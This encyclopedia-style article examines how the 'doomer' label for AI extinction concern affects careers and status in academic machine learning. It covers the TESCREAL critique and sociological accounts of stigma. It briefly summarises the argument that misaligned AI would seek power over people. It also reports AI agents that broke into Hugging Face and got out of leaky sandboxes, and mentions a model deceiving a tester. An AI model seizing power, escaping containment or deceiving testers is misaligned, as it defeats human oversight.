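# Stigma of the "doomer" label in academic machine learning

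## Extinction concern and how academic machine learning awards status

"Doomer" is a usually pejorative label for a person who thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, say they lose respect, publications, jobs or collaborators because of the label, and that junior colleagues keep quiet to avoid it. The view behind the label is extinction concern, the belief that advanced AI has a large enough chance of causing human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, to justify serious preventive effort now. People who hold this belief disagree about whether the catastrophe is likely or only possible.

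### The argument for extinction concern

The argument starts from the prospect that developers will build AI systems that pursue goals, and that plan and act in the world better than people do. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things, such as continued operation, resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lays out the further premise that alignment is hard, meaning that developers struggle to give a system the values they intend, or at least to be confident that they have succeeded before the system starts acting in the world. A very capable system with the wrong goals would then have a reason to take power from people and perhaps the means to keep it. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future, or die out.

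Philosophers dispute several of these steps. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the formal proofs do not support worries about catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe requires not just that many agents would find power useful, but that they would pursue their goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A leading theorem on the subject defines power only as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong and the empirical evidence at the time as weak.

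Many academics in machine learning have never looked at the argument for extinction risk closely enough to take a side. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 70 percent of the academics in his survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, though only about a tenth of the people he wrote to replied.

### AI safety and AI ethics

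AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, and only some of it comes from extinction concern. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes an older group of safety researchers, rooted in engineering, who work on assuring that real autonomous systems behave as they should, and a newer group who study the consequences of AI smarter than humans. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the newer group to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They also describe how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into technical topics, including harmful side effects, programs that exploit flaws in their reward signal, and systems that fail when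 conditions change. Researchers can work on any of these topics without believing that AI threatens human survival, so their publications don't reliably show whether they believe it.

AI ethics is research on the harms AI does to people and groups now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Its researchers draw on critical theory and the social study of science as well as computing, and they tend to ask whose interests a system serves. Many of them object to extinction concern because it diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. The dispute reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also working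 to reduce the risks of AI.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors in the same field. People usually write papers with others who study the same thing, so the figure cannot show that the two groups avoid each other. The fields also overlap more than it suggests, since 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both.

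Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how 3,555 papers in AI safety and AI ethics treated the other field. They classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement", a category that includes papers that never mention the other field. Only 32 papers counted as radical confrontation, meaning a direct effort to discredit the other side, and this was more common in ethics papers than in safety papers. This suggests that little of any hostility between the two groups gets into research papers. It is probably more common in talks, social media and private conversation, where it is much harder to count.

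Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also note that ethics researchers have two main conferences, while there is no peer-reviewed conference just for safety. Safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead. To get the credit that comes with peer review, they mostly have to submit to general venues, where reviewers may not work on safety.

### From fringe topic to public statement

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. In its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel expressed scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*).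 It suggested outreach to explain how unlikely these radical outcomes were. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist".

Much of the field had not thought about AI takeover enough to be sceptical of it. *Diary of a Doomer* is a memoir by a researcher who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. The researcher wondered whether the experts had good reasons not to worry or looked forward to AI replacing humanity, and found that most had not thought about it. The memoir is one person's memory of one department. It describes talk of takeover as "way more fringe than deep learning, even", at a time when deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, was itself only beginning to leave the margins of the field it later dominated.

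*Diary of a Doomer* records that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the risk at a conference panel in 2013 and published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014. A few months later Bostrom, an academic philosopher, made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Selman, a "good fraction" of AI researchers changed their minds in the five years after the panel, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. If he is right, technical progress did more than any book to make the subject respectable.

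The dispute that followed was partly over who was entitled to speak for the field. In the subtitle of an article replying to Bostrom, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni claimed that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* countered that Bostrom had surveyed the most cited researchers about that threat, while Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Both sides appealed to expert opinion, so it mattered whether experts felt free to state their views.

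On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant partly to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. The organisers therefore believed that people were holding back, but they offered no evidence of this.

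More than a hundred professors of AI signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. It adds that the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leader from Meta had signed. The prominent names on the statement's page include a few assistant professors, among them Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later co-author of the comparison of safety and ethics papers, but most are far more senior. An organisation displays its famous supporters first, so their seniority is weak evidence about whether younger researchers hesitated. But the list does show that by 2023 some of the most honoured people in the field could publicly express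 concern about extinction.

The signatories disagreed about how likely the catastrophe was. That year, Bengio put the chance at about 20 percent, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, put it at more than 80 percent. Advocates collected their remarks in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. In September 2026, the heads of AI companies were arguing publicly about whether to slow down, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

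### How an academic career is made, and what each judge can see

The "doomer" label can do more damage to a doctoral student than to a chief executive, because the student's future depends on a long series of judgements by other people. Those people differ in how much they know about the student.

| Step | Who judges | Do they know who the researcher is? | Can they tell what the researcher believes? |
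|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Reviewers and an area chair | Reviewers should not, though a preprint can reveal it | Mainly from the text of the paper |
| Supervision | One professor, sometimes two | Yes | Usually, from regular contact |
| Recommendation letters | Senior colleagues who write, committees who read | Yes | The writer often can; the reader may learn it from the letter |
| Faculty hiring | A search committee and the department | Yes | Often, from statements, interviews and online posts |
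| Grants | Reviewers and the funder's staff | Usually | From the proposal and the applicant's public record |
| Co-authorship | The prospective co-author | Yes | Often, from conversation or reputation |

Papers come first because everyone who later judges a researcher looks at them. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important. Its review is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. NeurIPS (2026) rejects submissions that identify their authors and forbids reviewers from searching for authors' identities. But it lets authors post a version under their own names online before or during review, and a reviewer who comes across one by accident may continue reviewing. The blinding is weakest for well-known researchers and for small topics where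 people recognise each other's work.

Even perfect blinding would hide only the authors' names. If a paper opens by saying its method might help prevent human extinction, a reviewer may infer, rightly or wrongly, that its authors believe this. The reviewer must then score the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and significance leaves the most room for the reviewer's own opinion of extinction concern. NeurIPS tells its area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". The warning does not mention AI safety, but it shows that the organisers do not think anonymity makes reviewing neutral.

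NeurIPS reviewers normally cannot see who funded a paper, because the conference asks authors to name their funders and competing interests in the final version, after acceptance. Support from a donor with ties to effective altruism should therefore not affect the review unless something else reveals it. The conference also bars a researcher's supervisor, recent co-authors, colleagues at the same institution, family and close friends from reviewing the work.

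Those excluded colleagues have a lot of influence everywhere else. A supervisor helps choose the student's topic, pays for computing time, makes introductions and writes the letter that hiring committees read most carefully. The letter is usually confidential, so a student may never find out that a supervisor described them as bright but preoccupied with science fiction. If the letter is only lukewarm, the student has even less to object to.

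A search committee reads each candidate's publications, research statement and letters, then invites a few candidates to give talks and meet the department. Its members can look up anything a candidate has said in public. They also have to guess whether the candidate will attract students and funding, so a member who has no objection to extinction concern might still mark down a candidate who has expressed it, for fear of what others will think. Grant reviewers normally see the applicant's name and record too, because part of their task is to judge whether the team can do the work. Co-authorship has no formal procedure, so nobody records why a researcher did or didn't answer an email from a potential collaborator.

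A label attached to a person can do harm most easily at the stages of academic evaluation that leave the fewest records. In blind review, by contrast, a reviewer may penalise a view without knowing who holds it, but the scores and written comments leave a record.

### Four separate claims

People who complain about the "doomer" label usually tell a single story, in which a researcher speaks up about extinction risk and suffers for it. That story contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

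The claim that extinction concern carries a stigma in academic machine learning can mean four things. The first is that colleagues mock or belittle researchers for this concern, going beyond criticism of their arguments. The second is that researchers who share the concern, especially junior ones, hide it because they expect a penalty. They might do this even if no penalty existed. The third is that reviewers score papers lower for mentioning extinction risk than they would score the same work without it. The fourth is that researchers known for extinction concern get worse jobs, less support from supervisors and fewer collaborators than equally good researchers without that reputation.

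## What "doomer" and "TESCREAL" mean, and who uses them

"Doomer" is a name for people who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven ideologies (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat as one bundle. They argue that this belief about AI, along with several others, came from that bundle. People who use either word mostly dislike what it describes.

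### One word for several beliefs

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a reference site that AI safety specialists and volunteers write, separates three beliefs that can earn someone the label:

- Extinction is plausible enough to pay attention to, and to make trade-offs to prevent.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth trying to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold this view.
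- Extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. Few people think this about AI, although "doomer" often has this sense in arguments about climate change.

A person only has to believe extinction is plausible to be concerned about it. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent can favour serious precautions for the same reason that people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But "doom" ordinarily means a more or less certain fate, so listeners who hear this person called a doomer will probably picture someone who expects everybody to die. They may then dismiss the modest claim because the extreme one sounds absurd, even though nobody has argued against the modest one. The confusion can also help advocates who think extinction very likely, because they can point to everyone who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as if all the signatories shared that view.

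AISafety.info reports a proposal by Rob Bensinger to replace "doomer" with several terms based on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. None of his terms has caught on. People below 2 percent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. People from 2 to 20 percent would be "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 "AGI-grim". On their 2023 estimates, Bengio would be on the line between wary and alarmed and Hendrycks would be grim, but "doomer" covers both. Bensinger also proposed separate names for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, because people who agree about the odds can still disagree about what to do.

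People also occasionally apply "doomer" more loosely, to the idea that AI will put artists out of work or even that AI will never achieve much. Outside AI, it can mean anyone gloomy about technology or the future. That sense is especially misleading here, because many people who worry about extinction from AI are otherwise enthusiastic about technological progress.

### Insult, shorthand and identity

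People who oppose concern about extinction use the label most, often alongside comparisons to religion. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man had apparently been worried about extinction, and his lawyer and parents said he had a history of mental illness. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of the murderer Charles Manson. AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

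Academic writers use milder versions of "doomer". In *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Quinn (2026) praised a book for cutting through "AI hype and doomerism", as though these were two forms of the same exaggeration. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) advertised a discussion of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". A researcher who works on AI safety because of concern about extinction fits both of Pinker's categories.

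A few people call themselves doomers. The memoir *Diary of a Doomer* uses the word in its title, and some people who work on AI risk around Berkeley have used it as neutral shorthand for a real cluster of opinions. Others use it when replying to someone who has just used it against them, partly to make it less hurtful. But people who fit the description seem to adopt the label much less often than outsiders apply it.

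Some members of rationalist and effective altruist web forums have argued that even friendly use of "doomer" does harm. In their view, the label turns a belief that AI is dangerous, held on the evidence so far, into an identity. It also creates an opposing group of non-doomers, and because people tend to agree with their friends, the two groups soon look like tribes. Changing one's mind then means leaving a tribe, which is harder than revising an estimate. They would prefer a description, such as "people who think extinction more than 80 percent likely", and they consider its length an advantage because it makes people say what they mean.

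One forum member objected that social media produces the tribes and would go on doing so whatever words people used. Another pointed out that somebody will name a movement that spends millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and that this one had not settled on a name for itself. "AI safety" now covers a lot of work that has nothing to do with extinction. "AI pessimist", the most popular substitute, would include people who think AI is useless or oppressive and find talk of extinction ridiculous. These objections explain why the word survives, but they don't answer the worry about identity. Nobody seems to have tested whether calling people doomers makes them, or anyone else, less willing to change their minds.

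### LeCun, Chollet, Bender and Hanna on doomers

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the best-known scientist to attack doomers in public. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he called them "apocalyptic cults" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He was reacting to messages from an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, some of whose members described months of grief, panic and lost sleep. LeCun argued that prophecies of doom make people feel powerless, so they get depressed and give up instead of looking for solutions. He also said that a "relatively small number of radicals" with rich and frightened donors had gained major influence over policymakers, which had made it necessary to oppose them.

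François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described doomers and singularitarians, optimists who look forward to machines surpassing humanity, as similar cults about the end of the world. He had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they believed AI would kill them within 20 years, and from others who had stopped because they believed it would soon make everyone rich.

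LeCun's complaint about despair applies to the few people who think extinction is inevitable and to frightened members of the public, but not to the campaigners, whom he criticises for having too much influence. A doctoral student who studies how to keep AI systems under control fits neither description, but "doomer" covers the student too.

LeCun repeated the argument in a May 2026 Axios interview, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said, without giving figures, that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would wipe out humanity. He also told people to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, and said that current systems were far from human-level intelligence.

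By October LeCun was blunter. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he called effective altruism "super toxic". *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports his reasons. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July had done what people asked of them, and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were full of holes. He was more worried that big companies would use fear of AI to shape regulation and shut out smaller competitors. These insults were aimed at a chief executive and a movement, so they don't show how LeCun would treat a student with the same views, though such a student might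 well wonder.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject extinction concern because they think companies have wildly exaggerated what AI is. LeCun, by contrast, thinks AI will become very capable and that engineers can keep it safe. In their book *The AI Con*, quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". Boosters are people who promise that AI will bring enormous benefits. Bender and Hanna argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. They describe the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". They also say that their podcast deliberately mocks AGI and related notions,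 an approach they call "ridicule as praxis". This doesn't establish whether the mockery stigmatises people or only attacks their ideas.

The comparison with a coin fits a company head who warns about extinction and keeps building well enough, but it fits Yudkowsky badly. He wants governments to stop the most advanced AI projects and says that only law can prevent extinction, which makes little sense if development is inevitable. The comparison also leaves out researchers who think a catastrophe is possible but have no opinion about a future utopia.

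### The TESCREAL argument

Bender and colleagues recommend Gebru and Torres's work as a guide to the ideologies behind doomerism. Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Torres noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the *Financial Times* and other outlets were already using it, and that Andreessen's Twitter profile had for a while described him as a "TESCREAList". Hardly anyone else seems to have applied the label to themselves.

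The table below draws on a digest of the paper by the group Globaia.

| Ideology | Main belief | People Gebru and Torres associate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Max More |
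| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass humans and change the world beyond recognition | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
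| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future may contain so many people that improving it matters more than almost anything else | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle partly because their memberships overlap. Bostrom helped found the main transhumanist association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, and later influenced effective altruism and longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded what became MIRI and the rationalist forum LessWrong.

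The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and agrees with part of the premise. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will help determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in liberal democracy. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held the rest. An effective altruist may well accept the argument about AI risk but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also considers cosmism nearly a synonym for extropianism, so listing both would make the bundle look larger than it is.

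Torres told Religion News Service that family disputes "can be vicious" even though relatives share most other things. Torres thinks effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, disagree mainly about timing. This makes the premise hard to test, because agreement and bitter disagreement both count as signs of kinship. A survey of how many people concerned about extinction hold each of the other beliefs would help settle it, since the biographies of a dozen leaders can't show what thousands of researchers think.

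**The ideologies share a history.** Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises this premise as a "common genealogy" that passes through transhumanism. Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. More and a colleague founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 as the first organised transhumanist movement, and some of its members later led the discussion of superintelligent machines. Rationalism and effective altruism developed together around 2010, and longtermism came out of effective altruism.

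Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the account "is highly polemical" and ignores the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He added that scholars had engaged with it little because Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres replied that the concept is still new and increasingly used, and that some anger is reasonable given how dangerous and often racist the movement is. This reply addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about omitted history. The links between particular people and organisations are fairly well documented, but it is much less clear that they form the main line of the history of AI.

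**Critics trace TESCREAL ideas to eugenics and say the prejudice survives.** Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal explains that the first wave of eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children, while a second wave, from the 1990s, hoped to improve human beings within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Gebru and Torres put transhumanism in this second wave and say that the old discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community.

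Their examples, as Globaia records them, include messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than clever ones. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, says the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ.

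Defenders of human enhancement answer that they don't share the prejudices of the first wave of eugenics, and that individuals would choose enhancement for themselves, whereas the state once forced sterilisation on people. Gebru and Torres doubt that this separates the two movements as cleanly as the defenders claim. The examples show that some influential people said ugly things or measured human worth in ugly ways, but a collection of quotations can't establish that an attitude is pervasive. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Huxley's presidency has no bearing on whether a machine-learning researcher is right to worry when she can't explain why her model deceived a tester.

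Gebru and Torres say that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI. As Jaiswal notes, they add that many people in the race don't subscribe to these ideologies, and that some may not notice how close they are to them. Their evidence includes the billionaires who have funded these movements. Religion News Service reports that Torres also points to Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and to Anthropic, which Torres calls "essentially an EA company" because of its founders and early backers.

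Altman's remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas influenced the founding of OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the AI race would not have happened without them. Lazar's point about other strands matters most here, because the founders of AI research already hoped to reproduce human intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the Extropy Institute existed, and companies now have obvious commercial reasons to pursue it. Yudkowsky also wants the race to stop. Torres can answer that Yudkowsky wants it to stop only until people know how to reach the same posthuman future safely, and that such a future would end our species anyway. Brennan objects in the same article that Yudkowsky is "profoundly anti-death", and that Torres counts an uploaded or enhanced person as somebody else while Brennan doesn't. Their disagreement here is as much about personal identity as about the causes of the AI race.

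**Calling this work "AI safety" hides its dangers.** Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can build a safe AGI. According to their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific task but can't properly test one without defined uses. Jaiswal writes that, in their view, talk of existential risk also lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products and escape responsibility for current harm.

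The argument about testing doesn't depend on eugenics or on any of the seven ideologies, and plenty of people with extinction concern could accept it. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they are a longtermist, because most people alive today would expect to be among the dead. Brennan also denies that people base their fears on tiny probabilities multiplied by trillions of future lives, since they usually expect dangerous AI fairly soon. Brennan belongs to the Bay Area's rationalist and effective altruist scene and is defending it, but that doesn't affect the logical point that a person can have extinction concern without believing in any part of TESCREAL.

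### People the labels don't fit

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023 although he thinks extinction very unlikely. These positions are consistent, since a government can reasonably prioritize preventing something that will probably never happen. His signature makes him a "doomer" if the word means someone who thinks the risk deserves serious effort, but he is nearly the opposite if it means someone who expects the worst. A colleague who had seen only his name on the list couldn't tell whether he expected extinction. The label "TESCREAList" would be even less informative to that colleague, since signing the statement requires no opinion about posthumans or space colonies.

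Gebru and Bender are pessimists about AI in the ordinary sense. They argue that it exploits workers, entrenches discrimination and concentrates power. Yet they reject concern about extinction, and the headline of a recent *Wired* interview with Gebru quotes her view that all the talk of doom is "meant to distract us". "Doomer" therefore refers to concern about one enormous, mostly future harm, and is a poor guide to how harmful someone thinks AI is.

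Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species disempowered and eliminated, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. These views meet the definition of extinction concern, because Torres believes that building AGI would end humanity and wants serious effort to prevent it. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree about why AGI would be fatal and what sort of future would be worth having, but they agree that it should not be built now.

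Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has warned for years about the risks of unreliable and badly regulated AI, but he also attacks doomers. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction, Marcus was among those who wrote replies. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, recommended Marcus's article and called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Marcus shows that a person can want AI regulated and find concern about extinction unconvincing. People miss that distinction when they call all supporters of regulation "doomers" or assume that critics of doomers are content with the industry.

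### Labels for people who doubt the risk

People who worry about extinction from AI also have insulting names for their opponents. The most common is probably "AI risk denier", or "denialist". On the rationalist forums, one member imagined that critics would answer a complaint about "doomer" by saying the other side had started it with "AI Risk Deniers". Another member doubted that anyone had used the phrase, and the first could remember only one case, a social media meme that had infuriated a well-known sceptic. Yampolskiy is more polite in his survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, though he draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism.

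Calling someone a "doomer" is unfair because it treats a concern as a prophecy. "Denier" is unfair for a different reason, because it suggests that a person is refusing to accept overwhelming evidence, as people do when they deny climate change or the Holocaust. Philosophers still dispute several steps of the argument that AI will cause extinction, so calling a sceptic a denier treats an open question as settled.

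"Accelerationist" is less of an insult because many of the people it describes chose it. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took the name partly to mock effective altruism.

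## When a label is stigma and when it is disagreement

Sociologists use the word "stigma" when a label and a loss go together. The usage comes from Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which defined it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that makes its bearer a "tainted, discounted" person in the eyes of others. By this standard, it is not stigma when colleagues call someone a doomer and that person loses nothing, or when a department rejects a doomer for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction.

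Goffman wrote mostly about disability, mental illness and criminal records, though he also included radical politics. He argued that whether a trait is discrediting depends on who is judging. Concern about extinction is ordinary at an AI safety institute in Berkeley and may be embarrassing in a robotics laboratory a few miles away. This concern is also not visible to others. Goffman called people with a hidden trait "discreditable" and thought their main problem was controlling who found out.

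Pachankis and Wang also count political beliefs outside the mainstream as a possible source of stigma, and suggest that people who stigmatise such beliefs are protecting their own sense of purpose. This is a guess, but the same might be true of a professor who has spent thirty years building AI and hears a student say it could kill everyone.

### Link and Phelan's definition

Researchers after Goffman applied his idea of stigma to subjects ranging from leprosy to exotic dancing, often without defining it. Link and Phelan (2001) tried to make it more precise in *Conceptualizing Stigma*. They say stigma exists when people label a difference, connect it to a negative stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and take status and opportunities away from those they labelled. The people doing this must also have enough power for it to have consequences.

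**Labelling.** People ignore most of the differences between one another, so a difference becomes important only through a social process. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "attribute" because people attach labels to each other, sometimes wrongly, as when they called women witches. In a machine-learning department, a student would be labelled if colleagues knew her as "the doomer", perhaps only because she studies programs that exploit flaws in their reward signal. Mentioning that she signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, if she did, would not be labelling in this sense.

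Stereotyping someone means assuming from a label that they have traits they may not have. Colleagues might assume that a doomer is gullible, follows Yudkowsky, or would rather write blog posts than run experiments. Such assumptions save effort. In one experiment that Link and Phelan describe, people had to form an impression of someone while doing another task, such as turning off a beeping computer. Those who were given a label for the person, such as "artist" or "skinhead", managed this better than those who weren't. A hiring committee with hundreds of applications has the same reason to take shortcuts. But a committee member who reads an applicant's papers and finds her experiments careless isn't stereotyping her.

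**Separation.** In *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Bristow and colleagues saw the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter as a sign of "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones. A department would have a small version of this conflict if its members stopped inviting the student to lunch because she was "one of the Berkeley people". Separate seminars for safety and computer vision wouldn't count, since researchers routinely divide by subject.

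**Status loss and discrimination** occur when people talk over the student in meetings, her supervisor writes her a less enthusiastic recommendation letter, or a committee passes her over. Losing an argument doesn't count, and neither do hard questions after her talk if every speaker gets them.

Link and Phelan's definition of stigma requires power. Students who call a sceptical professor a "denier" may also stereotype and avoid him, but by this definition they haven't stigmatised him, because they have no say in his salary or grants. He has power over them, so he can do real damage by calling one of them a "doomer".

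Which side has more power also depends on the setting. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that leading scientists had backed the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists greet such warnings with awe, and cited Bender's view that they ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". People worried about extinction may therefore have the advantage in the news, but that does little to help a student whose supervisor finds the subject ridiculous.

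### Enacted stigma, felt stigma and stigma by association

The sociologist Graham Scambler and the neurologist Anthony Hopkins distinguished two forms of stigma in a 1986 study of people with epilepsy. Enacted stigma is being treated worse because of a label. Felt stigma is the expectation of worse treatment, whether or not it would occur, and the shame that goes with it. They found that many people hid their epilepsy from employers and others, and that the fear of discrimination disrupted their lives more than discrimination did.

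Stigma is harder to measure when researchers hide their beliefs. Colleagues can't reject a researcher for a belief they don't know about, so a department where everyone is afraid to mention extinction might have no cases of mistreatment. A shortage of complaints could mean that colleagues are tolerant or that researchers don't reveal their views.

Stigma by association means treating someone worse because of the people or movement they are linked to. Goffman called it "courtesy stigma" and gave examples such as the family of a convict. It can affect researchers who aren't concerned about extinction, for instance because they share an office or a funder with someone who is.

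### The counterfactual test

A researcher with extinction concern can get a bad result for at least four reasons other than stigma against that concern:

- The evaluator thinks the argument is wrong. A reviewer who finds a gap in a proof that AI systems will seek power would object to the gap whoever had written the proof.
- The evaluator thinks the topic is a low priority. Yampolskiy cites Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who considers the distant future too uncertain to plan for and prefers more immediate and better defined problems.
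- The evaluator thinks the work is weak, perhaps because the experiments were too small or lacked a proper comparison.
- The evaluator dislikes a movement the researcher belongs to. A professor can think effective altruism is a bad influence and refuse to speak at its events without mistreating anyone. If the professor marks down a job application because the candidate once had a scholarship from an effective altruist fund, that is stigma by association.

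One can distinguish stigma from disagreement by asking whether evaluators would have treated the same work by the same person better without the label. If so, the label did the harm. This test doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity, which is useful because evaluators don't always know their own reasons. A reviewer may sincerely believe that a paper is weak but have searched it for weaknesses only because its first paragraph mentioned extinction.

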